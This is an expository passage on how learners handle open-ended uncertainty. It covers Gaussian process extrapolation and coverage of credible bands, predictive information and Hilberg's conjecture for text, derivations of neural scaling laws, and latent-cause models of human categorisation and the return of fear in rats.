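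The agent is confident far from its data because it assumes the temperature follows a straight line. At 100 metres, the line's standard deviation is 0.33 degrees after 10,000 readings and keeps falling with more readings. If the temperature levels off beyond 10 metres, the agent will be wrong there, and more readings inside the interval will only make it more confident.

### A smoother prior with no uncertainty left

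A Gaussian process does not always remain uncertain away from the data. Suppose the agent replaces exp(−distance) with exp(−distance²/2), a version of the commonly used squared-exponential covariance. The prior variance is still 1 and the curve is still nonparametric, but knowing the temperature at every point between 0 and 10 metres now leaves no uncertainty at 11 metres or anywhere else.

The reason is smoothness. Curves drawn from the first prior are so jagged that they have no slope at any point, so the only useful information for predicting beyond 10 metres is the temperature at 10 metres. Curves drawn from the second have a slope, a rate of change of slope, and so on without end. If the agent knows the temperature at 10 metres and its first m derivatives there, the share of the variance left at 11 metres is

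1 − e⁻¹ (1 + 1 + 1/2! + … + 1/m!)

This is 63% when the agent knows only the temperature, 26% when it also knows the slope, 8% when it knows the second derivative too, and 0.4% when it knows all derivatives up to the fourth. As the number of known derivatives grows, the sum in brackets tends to e, so the uncertainty tends to zero. An agent that knows the curve exactly on any interval ending at 10 metres, even one a centimetre long, can calculate all the derivatives. Predictions further out need more derivatives, but the limit is zero at every distance. At 15 metres, 45% of the variance is left after 25 derivatives.

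Noisy readings determine high derivatives very poorly, so the agent remains somewhat uncertain about the curve at 11 metres after any finite number of readings. Enough readings can bring this uncertainty arbitrarily close to zero, which was not possible under the first prior.

The Matérn family of covariances lies between these extremes, and its members differ in how many derivatives their curves have. Under the one-derivative member, (1 + √3 × distance) × exp(−√3 × distance), knowing the whole interval still leaves 67% of the variance at 11 metres. Three agents with the same perfect record of the first 10 metres could therefore have 86%, 67% and none of their original variance left at 11 metres, because they assume different covariances.

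An agent that isn't sure which covariance to use can put a prior on the choice and learn about it from the readings. With enough readings, it can tell a jagged curve from a smooth one. But even a perfect record of the curve inside the interval can leave the agent permanently unsure how uncertain its predictions should be. Suppose the covariance is v × exp(−distance/ℓ), with both the variance v and the length scale ℓ unknown. The jaggedness of the curve inside the interval determines the ratio v/ℓ exactly, but nothing in the interval determines v and ℓ separately. If both are 1, the standard deviation at 11 metres is 0.93 degrees, and if both are 10, it is 1.35.

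The squared-exponential prior also excludes some ordinary possibilities. A cold spring at 12 metres might chill the water around it without affecting the first 10 metres. No curve from this prior can behave that way, because its shape inside the interval determines its shape outside. The agent's zero uncertainty therefore does not account for the possibility of such a spring.

### How fast a curve can be learned

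Inside the interval, the squared error of the line falls as 1/n. For a curve of unknown shape the rate is slower, and a simple argument shows by how much. Suppose the agent estimates the temperature at a point from the readings in a window of width h around it. A curve of smoothness s (roughly, one with s derivatives) departs from a simple local fit by about hˢ, which contributes h²ˢ to the squared error. If temperature depends on d variables, such as distance, depth and time of day, the window is a d-dimensional box containing about nhᵈ readings, and noise contributes 1/(nhᵈ). A narrow window makes the first term small and the second large. The best compromise makes them about equal, with h = n^(−1/(2s + d)), and gives a squared error of order

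n^(−2s/(2s + d))

This is the best rate any method can guarantee in one dimension, as Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015) confirm in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*.

With s = 2 and one dimension, the exponent is −4/5, so cutting the squared error tenfold takes about 18 times as much data, compared with 10 times for the line. In ten dimensions, the exponent is −2/7 and the same reduction takes about 3,200 times as much data. Cutting the typical error tenfold takes 100 times as much data for the line, about 316 times for the curve in one dimension, and ten million times in ten dimensions. A function of ten variables would need a smoothness of 20 to be as easy to learn as a function of one variable with a smoothness of 2.

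The jagged curves in the table have a smoothness of about one half, which gives an exponent of −1/2. A hundred times as many readings should therefore reduce the squared error about tenfold, and at 5 metres it falls from 0.22 to 0.022.

As with the butterflies, the slow rate applies only to some questions. To estimate the average temperature over the 10 metres, the agent can pool all its readings, and after 100 of them the standard deviation for that average is about 0.10 degrees under either the line or the first Gaussian process. The detailed shape takes so much data because each narrower window brings in features that the wider ones had averaged away.

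### When to trust the error bands

A 95% credible band is a region around the estimated curve that contains the true curve with 95% probability under the agent's posterior. If the true curve were drawn from the agent's prior, such bands would contain it 95% of the time on average. A stricter test is to fix one true curve, generate many data sets from it, and count how often the resulting bands contain it. This frequency is the band's coverage.

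For a model like the line, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem ensures that 95% credible regions have about 95% coverage in large samples, so the prior hardly matters. *On the Bernstein–von Mises theorem with infinite-dimensional parameters* (Freedman, 1999) showed that this match between credibility and coverage fails even in very simple nonparametric models. Freedman represented the unknown curve as an infinite list of numbers, which we can think of as the strengths of faster and faster waves that add up to the curve. The agent observes each strength with an error of variance 1/n, and in Freedman's main example the agent's prior variance for the ith strength is 1/i².

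Let T be the total squared distance between the agent's estimate and the truth. The agent's posterior for T has a mean of about 1.57/√n and a standard deviation of about 1.25/n^(3/4), or 0.0157 and 0.0013 when n = 10,000. When the true curve is fixed and only the data vary, the variance of T is an eighth smaller, because that eighth has become bias, an error that is the same in every data set of that size. As n grows, this bias drifts up and down. For almost every true curve drawn from the agent's prior, there are sample sizes at which T is centred many standard deviations above the agent's posterior mean, so the agent's 95% region nearly always misses the truth. At other sample sizes, the region nearly always contains it. Freedman called the need to compute coverage separately in each problem the "sad lesson for inference", and extended the warning to models with a large but finite number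 of parameters.

The damage in this example is limited, because the estimate still converges on the truth. A slightly larger region would also contain the truth, since the standard deviation of T is only 8% of its mean at n = 10,000 and this percentage shrinks faster than the drift grows. Nickl (2015), in *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"*, therefore attributes the failure to insisting on exactly 95%. He and Ismaël Castillo had recovered exact coverage by changing the shape of the region, measuring distance in a way that gives less weight to fast waves.

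A more serious problem is that the agent rarely knows how smooth the curve is. A prior rougher than the true curve usually gives adequate coverage but a poorer estimate, while one that is too smooth can make the error bands far too narrow, with coverage close to zero. The usual solution is to estimate the smoothness from the data, and Szabó and colleagues studied how this affects the error bands.

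They found true curves that lie far outside the bands. With n observations, the agent can distinguish only a limited number of waves from noise. For a curve of smoothness 1, the limit is roughly ten waves when n is 1,000 and a hundred when n is a million. If the curve has no waves just below the limit and strong ones just above it, the agent concludes that the curve is smoother than it is and draws a narrow band in the wrong place. In one simulation, the true curve consisted almost entirely of the first, third and fiftieth waves. At some noise levels, the estimate was far from the true curve but had a very narrow band around it.

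No method avoids this entirely. Nickl explains that a band that was always reliable and as narrow as the curve's smoothness allowed could be used to test whether the curve belonged to a given smoothness class. No such test works for all possible curves.

Szabó and colleagues therefore excluded the troublesome curves with a "polished tail" condition. It requires that, beyond any sufficiently high frequency, the total energy of all remaining waves is at most a fixed multiple of the energy in the next block. The agent can then use the waves it can detect to judge the size of those it can't. For curves that meet the condition, coverage tends to 100% if the agent enlarges its region by a large enough constant factor, and the region still shrinks at close to the best possible rate.

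They give three reasons for thinking that few curves violate the condition. First, the curves that violate it form a small set in a suitable topological sense. Second, excluding them makes the estimation problem hardly any easier. Third, nearly every curve drawn from any of the priors satisfies the condition, so an agent that believes one of those priors already accepts it. The third reason resembles the guarantee in Doob's theorem and will not persuade anyone who doubts the prior. The other two depend less on the agent's beliefs, but they also describe curves in general and can't show that a particular pond's curve satisfies the condition.

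Nickl objected that nobody knows how large the enlargement factor should be, and that practitioners want a simple rule, such as discarding the 5% of posterior draws furthest from the centre. He also noted that reliable bands can exist under a weaker condition than the polished tail. In *Rejoinder to discussions of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"* (2015), Szabó and colleagues replied that the alternative regions proposed by Castillo and Nickl work by removing bias from the problem, and that balancing bias against variance makes nonparametric estimation hard. They also showed that an agent that puts a prior on the smoothness, as a stricter Bayesian would, gets the same coverage as one that estimates it, so the shortcut of estimating the smoothness does not cause the coverage failures.

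The squared-exponential covariance performs especially badly. In *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, Hadji and Szabó (2019) proved for a closely related prior that coverage tends to zero for a large and representative class of curves when the agent estimates the length scale from the data. They also simulated ordinary regression with the squared-exponential covariance itself, repeating each experiment 100 times and recording how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true curve at three points.

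| Method and number of observations | Coverage at the curve's peak | Coverage at x = 0.25 | Coverage at x = 0.75 | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, n = 100 | 1% | 84% | 98% | 0.40 |
| Standard, n = 1,000 | 0% | 57% | 97% | 0.18 |
| Intervals widened by ln n, n = 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Rougher covariance, n = 1,000 | 50% | 97% | 98% | 0.43 |

The standard intervals are acceptable where the curve is gentle but useless at its peak, which the method smooths away. More data makes them narrower without making them more accurate. Widening every interval by a factor of log n restores coverage but makes the intervals about seven times as wide. Hadji and Szabó prefer to adjust the estimated scale so that the prior favours rougher curves. This adjustment is provably reliable in their idealized model if the region is also enlarged by a constant factor, but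 in the simulation the adjusted intervals still missed the peak half the time. The original method works for curves as smooth as the prior assumes, with a similar enlargement. Hadji and Szabó also suggest a Matérn covariance, which captured the true curve better but took much longer to compute.

Good coverage is more likely for single summaries, such as the average temperature. *Frequentist Coverage of Bayes Posteriors in Nonlinear Inverse Problems with Gaussian Priors* (2024) reports good coverage for weighted averages of an unknown function, even in a setting where the Bernstein–von Mises theorem fails. *Scalable Bayesian Quadrature via Operator-Adapted Features* (2026) gives conditions under which intervals for integrals have at least the stated coverage in large samples.

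None of these results helps at 11 metres. As readings between 0 and 10 metres accumulate, the first Gaussian process's 95% interval at 11 metres settles at 1.8 degrees either side of its prediction. The true temperature is either inside that range or outside it, so the coverage for a given pond tends to 100% or to zero. *Online scalable Gaussian processes with conformal prediction for guaranteed coverage* (2024) uses conformal prediction to correct for badly fitting models, setting the width of each interval according to the errors of earlier predictions. But errors made between 0 and 10 metres can't show how wide an interval should be beyond 10 metres.

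### How people continue a curve

People extrapolate constantly, usually with more confidence than an agent whose covariance is exp(−distance). Psychologists, including Lucas and colleagues (2015), have used Gaussian processes to model how people learn functions. This raises the question of which covariance function best describes people's prior assumptions.

One proposal is that people combine simple patterns. *Structure learning and the growth of knowledge* (Gershman, 2018) illustrates this with monthly airline passenger numbers, which show a rising trend and a yearly cycle. A compositional prior adds and multiplies a few basic covariance functions. A straight line with bell-curve priors on its height and slope is a Gaussian process, so a trend plus a cycle is one possible combination.

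Such a prior changes the prediction at 11 metres. If the curve is a straight line plus a pattern that repeats exactly every 2 metres, the repeating part of the temperature is the same at 11 metres as at 9 metres, where the agent has already seen it. The agent can learn the trend from the rest of the data. Its uncertainty outside the interval then falls towards zero, as it did for the line, even though the repeating pattern can have any shape.

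Gershman describes experiments by Schulz and colleagues (2017) that tested whether people think this way. Participants saw part of a curve and chose between three continuations. One came from a compositional covariance, one from the squared-exponential, and one from a spectral mixture, a flexible covariance that can imitate many patterns without building them from simple parts. When the curves came from the compositional covariance, people preferred the compositional continuation, though they may simply have recognized the correct answer. They still preferred it in a second experiment, where the curves came from the spectral mixture.

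Another experiment, which did not limit participants to three options, used their choices to steer a chain of sampled curves. The chain was designed to visit each kind of curve in proportion to its probability in the participant's mind, and the resulting distribution also favoured compositional structure. In other tasks, people found compositional patterns easier to remember and noticed changes in them more readily, which suggests that this structure affects more than prediction.

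The second experiment is the most informative about leftover uncertainty, because it shows people extending regularities that the process generating the curve did not contain. This result fits a strong prior for simple, combinable patterns better than a general ability to find the right covariance. But a choice between continuations shows only which one a person finds most plausible. Someone who is nearly certain that a cycle will continue would make the same choice as someone who thinks it only slightly more likely than the alternatives. To tell them apart, an experimenter would also have to ask for a range around each prediction and check how quickly people widen it as the predictions move away from the data.

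## Written text: a source with ever more to learn

The agent learns less from each new temperature reading of the pond than from the one before, and someone learning a language likewise learns less from each new page. To compare such cases, we need to know how quickly the gains shrink and whether their sum is finite. We can determine both from a single quantity in information theory.

### What the past tells about the future

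Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define predictive information as the information that the past of a sequence carries about its future. If H is entropy,

predictive information = H(past) + H(future) − H(past and future)

We can measure it in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits). Noise cancels out because it adds as much to the last term as to the first two together. For example, under a uniform prior on the coin's bias, 1,000 tosses have an average entropy of 503 nats, of which 500 are noise and 3 are information about the bias. Only the information about the bias helps to predict later tosses. Bialek and colleagues show that the fraction of an observer's information that is predictive always tends to zero as observations accumulate.

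Predictive information also measures the extra surprise an agent accumulates because it has to learn. An agent's surprise at an observation is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that observation. An agent that is still learning the latent variables is more surprised, on average, than one that already knows them. This average difference, the excess error, is the same mutual information that measured the coin's epistemic uncertainty. The sum of the excess errors over the first N observations is the predictive information that those observations carry about an infinite future.

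### Constant, logarithm and power

Bialek and colleagues simulated chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down, to show three ways predictive information can depend on the length of the stretch observed. In the first chain, each spin interacts only with its neighbours, at a fixed and known strength. Predictive information stays constant, because only the latest spin helps to predict the next. In the second, spins still interact only with their neighbours, but the strength changes to a new random value every 400,000 spins. An observer therefore has one number to learn, and predictive information grows as the logarithm of the length. In the third, spins interact at every distance, with strengths that also change. Longer stretches reveal weaker interactions between more distant spins, and predictive information grows as a power of the length.

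The logarithm comes from how precisely N observations determine a parameter. The posterior's width shrinks as 1/√N, so the number of values that the agent can tell apart grows as √N. Singling out one of them takes ln √N, or ½ ln N, nats. After 1,000 tosses, the coin's posterior was about 20 times narrower than its prior, and ln 20 is 3.0, which matches the 3 nats above. For K parameters the total is

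(K/2) ln N

plus a constant that depends on the prior.

Now suppose that the number of details the agent can resolve grows as N^ν, with ν between 0 and 1. A histogram whose bars get narrower as the sample grows is one example. Each detail adds about 1/(2N) to the excess error at the Nth observation, so N^ν details add ½N^(ν−1). Summing over all the observations gives

N^ν/(2ν)

Bialek and colleagues warn against replacing K with N^ν in the earlier formula, because the agent has had less relevant data about details that entered the model late. The substitution would give an extra factor of ln N. In their fully Bayesian example, a smooth distribution of unknown shape, the number of bars and the predictive information both grow as √N.

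The table compares ten parameters with a model that can resolve √N details, for which the formula gives exactly √N nats.

| Observations | Ten parameters: total (nats) | Ten parameters: excess error at the next observation | √N details: total (nats) | √N details: excess error at the next observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 46 | 0.0005 | 100 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 69 | 0.000005 | 1,000 | 0.0005 |
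| 100,000,000 | 92 | 0.00000005 | 10,000 | 0.00005 |

In both models the excess error tends to zero, so neither leaves a fixed amount of uncertainty beyond the noise. They differ in how much remains to be learned. A second million observations gives the agent 3.5 nats of information about the ten parameters and 414 nats about the growing set of details. The jagged temperature curve is like the growing set of details, in that 10,000 readings give about 220 nats of information about it and a million give about 2,230.

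Not every nonparametric model follows a power law. Under Pitman–Yor the number of species grows as a power of N, but under the Dirichlet process it grows only as a·ln N. By the same counting argument, the total information about species frequencies under the Dirichlet process grows as (a/4)(ln N)². This is slower than any positive power of N, but it eventually exceeds (K/2) ln N for any fixed K.

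The nonparametric total can also stay below the parametric one for a long time. √N overtakes the total for a ten-parameter model after about 1,300 observations, but a model with billions of parameters may have the larger total for as long as anyone collects data. Bialek and colleagues describe a patch of visual cortex with about five billion synapses. A person who moves their eyes three times a second gets only about a billion looks at the world in ten years of waking life. Bialek and colleagues suggest that it may be more useful to treat such a system as nonparametric, even though it has finitely many parameters.

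### Solomonoff's bound

A model can consider infinitely many hypotheses and still have a finite total. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that mixes all computable probability distributions, meaning those that some program can calculate. It gives a program of ℓ bits a prior weight of about 2^(−ℓ). If the true distribution μ has a program of ℓ bits, the mixture M gives any sequence x a probability of at least

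M(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ) μ(x)

because μ is one term in the mixture and no other term is negative. Taking logarithms, the mixture's total surprise exceeds that of an agent who knew μ all along by at most ℓ ln 2 nats. For a program of 1,000 bits this is 693 nats, whether the sequence has a million symbols or a trillion.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a version of the bound for deterministic sequences, in which the probabilities the mixture assigns to wrong next symbols sum to at most ℓ ln 2. For noisy sequences, *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes Solomonoff's original result, which limits the total squared distance between the mixture's predictions and the true probabilities.

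This is consistent with the coin, where the total for learning a single number is ½ ln N nats and grows without limit. That figure is an average over a continuous range of biases, almost all of which have endless binary expansions that no program can compute. N tosses reveal about ½ log₂ N of the binary digits, or 5 after a thousand tosses and 10 after a million. If the bias is exactly 0.7, a short program can specify it, and the mixture's total stops growing once it has effectively found that program.

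The bound requires realizability, meaning that some program computes the true probabilities. Even then, the bound doesn't show when an agent will have learned nearly everything. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* points out that a finite total loss forces later losses to become small, but an agent could keep learning new things from a source whose shortest program has a billion bits for longer than anyone observes the source.

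### Hilberg's conjecture

In 1951 Claude Shannon showed people passages of English and asked them to guess the next letter. The number of guesses they needed gave him bounds on the letter's entropy, which he thought levelled off after about 100 characters of context. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's results on logarithmic scales. *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) recounts that he saw a dozen points on "a straightish line" and conjectured that the entropy of a block of n characters grows as √n.

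Taken literally, this means that text has no noise in the long run, since √n characters' worth of entropy spread over n characters tends to zero. A weaker version of the conjecture lets each character also contribute a fixed amount h of entropy:

H(n) = hn + An^β

The predictive information between two adjacent blocks of length n is then

2H(n) − H(2n) = A(2 − 2^β)n^β

The noise term cancels, leaving the power term. *L²M* (2025) applies this idea to long-context language models. It uses the same algebra to show that the original conjecture implies the weaker one, but not the reverse.

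Łukasz Dębowski has worked on the conjecture for two decades. His Santa Fe process shows how a text could have this property. The process starts with an endless numbered list of yes-or-no facts, each settled by a fair coin toss. Each statement in the text reports one fact, picked at random with probability proportional to 1/k² for fact k, and no statement ever contradicts another. After n statements, a reader knows about 1.38√n facts. After a million statements, the reader has therefore learned about 1,380 facts at one bit each, or about 960 nats, and the next statement has a 0.07% chance of being about an unfamiliar fact. Solomonoff's bound doesn't apply, because no finite program can produce an endless list of random facts.

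In *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013), Dębowski connects the conjecture to the idea that texts refer repeatedly to a large body of knowledge. This seems a plausible explanation for why readers keep learning from text. It does not show that the body of knowledge is infinite, since a large but finite one would produce the same growth until the reader had learned nearly all of it.

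Dębowski also connects the conjecture to vocabulary. *Bounds for Algorithmic Mutual Information and a Unifilar Order Estimator* (2020) shows that the information shared by a text's two halves is roughly at least the number of facts one can predict from the text, and roughly at most the number of distinct words detectable in it. If the shared information grows as a power of text length, the vocabulary must grow at least that fast. Vocabularies do grow roughly as a power of text length, but this is weak evidence for the conjecture, because the inequality also allows a large vocabulary with little shared information.

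The same paper shows that the conjecture rules out a process with a fixed number of hidden states, because the information such a process carries from its past to its future is at most the logarithm of that number. A million hidden states would allow only 13.8 nats, however long the text.

Testing the conjecture is difficult because nobody can calculate the true entropy of text. In *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law*, Dębowski reported early fits with β near ½ for texts and ¼ for classical music, but said he had no clear idea how to verify the law. Researchers usually estimate entropy with a compression program, and a poor program can produce a power law where none exists. According to *Hilberg Exponents* (2014), the Lempel–Ziv method gives roughly power-law growth both for language and for a source with a fixed number of parameters. A better method, the switch distribution,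 gives power-law growth for language but only logarithmic growth for the parametric source, as Hilberg's conjecture predicts.

In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025), Dębowski considered the law a plausible candidate for a statistical universal of language. With one compression algorithm, it held more uniformly across texts than the familiar laws for word frequencies and vocabulary growth.

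### Shannon's game with language models

Large language models can play Shannon's guessing game with far longer contexts than people can. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured four models' average surprise per character on real text. On a large collection of web pages, the surprise kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. It also kept falling on Wikipedia, but seemed to level off on poetry. At long range, the surprise fell much more slowly than the short-range data would have suggested.

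A model's average surprise is only an upper bound on the entropy of the text, so a falling bound doesn't prove that the entropy falls. Scheibner and colleagues do have some evidence that doesn't depend on the models. Simple counts of character pairs show weak correlations between characters thousands of positions apart. They say they can't tell whether the differences between genres come from the texts or from what the models saw in training.

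These models had already learned English from enormous collections of text, so the experiment mostly measures how much one part of a passage helps them predict the rest. They might be inferring the passage's subject and style, which would act as latent variables shared by the whole text. Scheibner and colleagues consider this explanation and note that the entropy remaining once those variables are known would have to be below half a bit per character. Alternatively, distant parts of the text might depend on each other directly.

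*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) favours a version of the first explanation. It attributes the slow decline at long contexts to the reader's remaining uncertainty about the text's effective grammar, and its prediction agrees with the measurements of Scheibner and colleagues in that range. But it assumes that direct dependence adds little there, and entropy measurements alone can't test this assumption. Bialek and colleagues had shown that unknown parameters and long-range dependence can produce the same predictive information, and in some physical systems the two descriptions are exactly equivalent.

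### Why more data lowers the loss

Researchers measure how well a model has learned a language by its loss, which is its average surprise per token (a word or part of one). Neural scaling laws describe how the loss falls, approximately as a power law, as the training data, model size or computing budget grows. Kaplan and colleagues described all three cases in 2020. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues revised their advice on how to divide a computing budget. These early laws were fitted to experiments and did not explain the values of their exponents.

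Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent for training data from two measurements of the text itself. The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls roughly as n^(−β), where β is now a different exponent from Hilberg's. With P training tokens, random variation in the counts is about 1/√P, and it hides any weaker correlation. A model can therefore use context only up to a horizon of about

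P^(1/(2β))

tokens. The entropy of the next token, given n tokens of context, approaches its floor as n^(−γ). If the model quickly learns to use everything within its horizon, its loss above the floor falls as

P^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, they measured 0.265 and 0.94, which gives 0.141. Halving the loss above the floor should then take about 42 times as much data for the stories and about 136 times as much for Wikipedia. They also trained small language models from scratch on both collections, and the observed losses matched these exponents over most of the range they tested.

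This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the prediction has no parameter fitted to the learning curves. Scheibner and colleagues saw a similar pattern while training one of their models, which quickly approached its final performance at short contexts but improved much more slowly at long ones. However, the experiments by Cagnetta and colleagues covered horizons of only a few tens of tokens, so they leave open whether the theory holds for commercial models, which train on trillions of tokens and can use contexts of more than 100,000.

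### From a falling error to a growing total

If a model's excess error after P tokens is cP^(−α), with α below 1, its total excess is about

c P^(1−α)/(1 − α)

For a source with a fixed number of parameters, α = 1 and the total grows logarithmically. If the error falls faster (α > 1), the total is finite. With the exponents above, it grows as P^0.815 for the stories and P^0.859 for Wikipedia, both much faster than √P. A hundred times as much Wikipedia text would make the total 52 times as large. On its face, this puts text firmly in the nonparametric class.

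The inference assumes that the power law continues indefinitely, and TinyStories shows why that is doubtful. The models that wrote its stories are finite programs, so Solomonoff's bound applies and an ideal learner's total must eventually stop growing. Yet the TinyStories learning curve looks like a power law throughout the range that Cagnetta and colleagues tested. Human text could also come from a source with a finite but enormous number of things to learn, and its learning curve might look like a power law for as long as anyone has text to train on.

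The excess is the entropy above the floor, so estimating it also requires knowing the floor. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ by fitting a power law to the entropy over short contexts, without subtracting a floor. If the true floor is well above zero, the excess falls faster than their fit suggests, and the total grows more slowly.

The exponent may depend on the learner as well as the text. An inefficient learner accumulates more excess error than an ideal one, so its total can grow as a power even when the source has a fixed number of parameters, as happened with Lempel–Ziv. Cagnetta and colleagues expect simpler methods, such as shallow networks, to learn language more slowly. They also cite Barkeshli and colleagues (2026), who found power-law scaling on data with no obvious power law, such as random walks on graphs. A network's learning curve therefore gives an upper estimate of the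 predictive information in text. The direct measurements of correlation and entropy are better evidence about the text itself, but they cover only short distances.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines epiplexity as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. More precisely, it is the length of the program that, among those that run within a time limit, gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. The paper estimates it roughly as the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. For a power law, this area is α times the total excess (about 14% of it for Wikipedia), so it grows at the same rate as the excess.

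Finzi and colleagues expect epiplexity to grow with the size of a dataset, since more data usually reveals finer patterns. They can prove only a much weaker result, that under a standard assumption from cryptography, some sources have epiplexity that grows at least logarithmically. They describe this as far from the power laws seen in some natural data.

Their experiments with cellular automata show how much the observer's limits can matter. Each automaton is a row of 64 cells, each on or off, that changes according to a rule involving only a cell and its two neighbours. Networks had to predict the row after 48 steps. They quickly learned rule 15 but made no progress on rule 30, whose output they could not distinguish from noise. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly as they used more computation. Only 256 such rules exist, so eight bits are enough to specify one. Solomonoff's mixture would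 need little more than those eight bits and a short program for running the automaton, but the networks kept finding new structure in rule 54. Some of what remains to be learned from text may likewise be consequences that a reader with more computing power could already have worked out.

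## People and animals that add new causes and contexts

A child learning about animals and a laboratory rat learning about an experimenter's procedures both start without a list of the possibilities. They have to decide whether each new experience belongs with earlier ones or is something different. Since 1991, psychologists have modelled such decisions with priors that allow an unlimited number of categories, causes or contexts. Experiments give fairly good evidence that learners add new ones when they need them, but much weaker evidence that they could keep adding them without limit.

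### Anderson's categories

In 1991 the psychologist John Anderson published a rational model of how people form categories. His approach was to work out the best solution to a problem that minds face and then compare people's behaviour with it. In the model, a learner meets objects one at a time and sorts them into clusters. The prior depends on one number, c, the probability that any two objects belong to the same cluster. After n objects, the next one joins a cluster of k objects with probability

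ck/(1 − c + cn)

and starts a new cluster with probability (1 − c)/(1 − c + cn). Dividing the top and bottom of each fraction by c gives the Chinese restaurant process with a = (1 − c)/c. If two objects have an even chance of belonging together, a is 1. Gershman and Blei credit Anderson with discovering the rule independently of the statisticians. His full model is a Dirichlet process mixture.

Exact inference in such a mixture gives the same answer whatever order the objects arrive in. Anderson's learner uses a shortcut: it puts each object in its most probable cluster and never moves it. Its answer can therefore depend on the order, and it discards its uncertainty about the grouping. Suppose it sorts fish by weight, with the settings from the earlier pond example: a standard deviation of 2 grams within a group, group centres around 80 grams give or take 10, and a = 1. If fish weighing 80,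 77 and 83 grams arrive in that order, the learner puts them all in one group. If they arrive in the order 77, 83, 80, it forms two groups. Exact inference gives one group a probability of 38%, two groups 51% and three groups 11%, in either order.

People seem to use hidden groups in social life too. In an experiment that Gershman describes, participants learned which films several strangers preferred and then chose between films themselves. Two of the strangers had agreed with the participant equally often, but a third stranger's choices could make one of the two look like a member of the participant's own group. This changed whose advice people followed, which wouldn't have happened if they considered only how similar each stranger was to them. When the experimenters varied the third stranger's choices, the influence predicted by a model of hidden groups correlated at 0.78 with the influence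 they observed.

### Why fear comes back

Rats that receive a shock after a tone soon learn to freeze when they hear it. If the experimenter then plays the tone many times without a shock, a procedure called extinction, the freezing fades. The fear often returns, however, after a few weeks (spontaneous recovery) or after a single shock without the tone (reinstatement). Traditional theories, such as the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, do not predict this return because they explain the rat's behavior with a single association between tone and shock, which conditioning strengthens and extinction weakens.

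In 2010 Samuel Gershman, David Blei and Yael Niv proposed that the rat explains its experiences by an unknown number of latent causes, using the restaurant rule as its prior. A simplified calculation shows how this could preserve the fear. Suppose that a = 1 and the rat assumes each cause produces a shock on either 98% or 2% of trials, with both rates equally likely in advance. After three tones with shocks, it hears one without. The existing cause has a prior probability of 3/4 and gives this outcome a probability of 0.02, for a product of 0.015. A new cause has a prior probability of 1/4 and gives the outcome a probability of 1/2, for a product of 0.125. The probability that a new cause produced the outcome is therefore 0.125/(0.015 + 0.125), or about 89%.

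The rat learns mostly about the new cause from further tones without shocks. Its belief about the old cause hardly changes, so it would still expect a shock if it thought the old cause was active. *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* (Kennedy, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by Cochran and Cisler in which the animal initially assumes that the most recent cause is still active. This bias fades with time until the animal treats all the causes as equally probable. In the simplified example, the rat would then expect a shock about half the time, though it had expected almost none at the end of extinction. An isolated shock would also bring the fear back, because it is evidence that the old cause has returned.

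### Removing the shocks gradually

If an abrupt change leads the rat to infer a new cause, a gradual one might weaken the original fear instead. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*. They played rats three tones that each ended in a foot shock, and a day later played 24 more. The Standard group received no shocks in this second phase. The Gradual group received five shocks that became less frequent, on trials 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15. The Gradual Reverse group also received five, but they became more frequent, on trials 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15. All three groups heard the last nine tones without a shock.

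In the first experiment, the researchers tested 47 rats for spontaneous recovery 30 days later. In the second, they gave 32 rats two shocks without a tone the day after extinction and tested them for reinstatement a day after that. The table gives the average percentage of the tone that the rats spent freezing.

| Group | First experiment: end of extinction | First experiment: 30 days later | Second experiment: end of extinction | Second experiment: after reminder shocks |
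|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24% | 28% | 13% | 54% |
| Gradual | 30% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| Gradual Reverse | 27% | 34% | 23% | 56% |

The result for reinstatement is more impressive than the result after 30 days. Freezing rose by 41 percentage points in the Standard group and 33 in the Gradual Reverse group, but by only 6 in the Gradual group. The differences after 30 days are statistically significant but modest, and even the Standard group recovered little of its fear. The Gradual group also did worse than the Standard group in a test one day after extinction, so its advantage appeared only later. A 2021 *Corrigendum* by Gershman, Jones and colleagues removed one rat that had no data for the 30-day test. It changed a secondary result about the one-day test but not the main finding.

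The difference between the Gradual and Gradual Reverse groups suggests that the direction of change matters, but it is a problem for the simplest latent-cause model. Because both groups experienced the same number of tones and shocks, an exact Bayesian learner that treats trial order as irrelevant would make the same predictions after either schedule. Gershman and colleagues accept that a successful model of their data must represent how shock probabilities change over time. A learner that assigned each trial to a cause as it happened and never revised the assignment could also respond differently to the two schedules.

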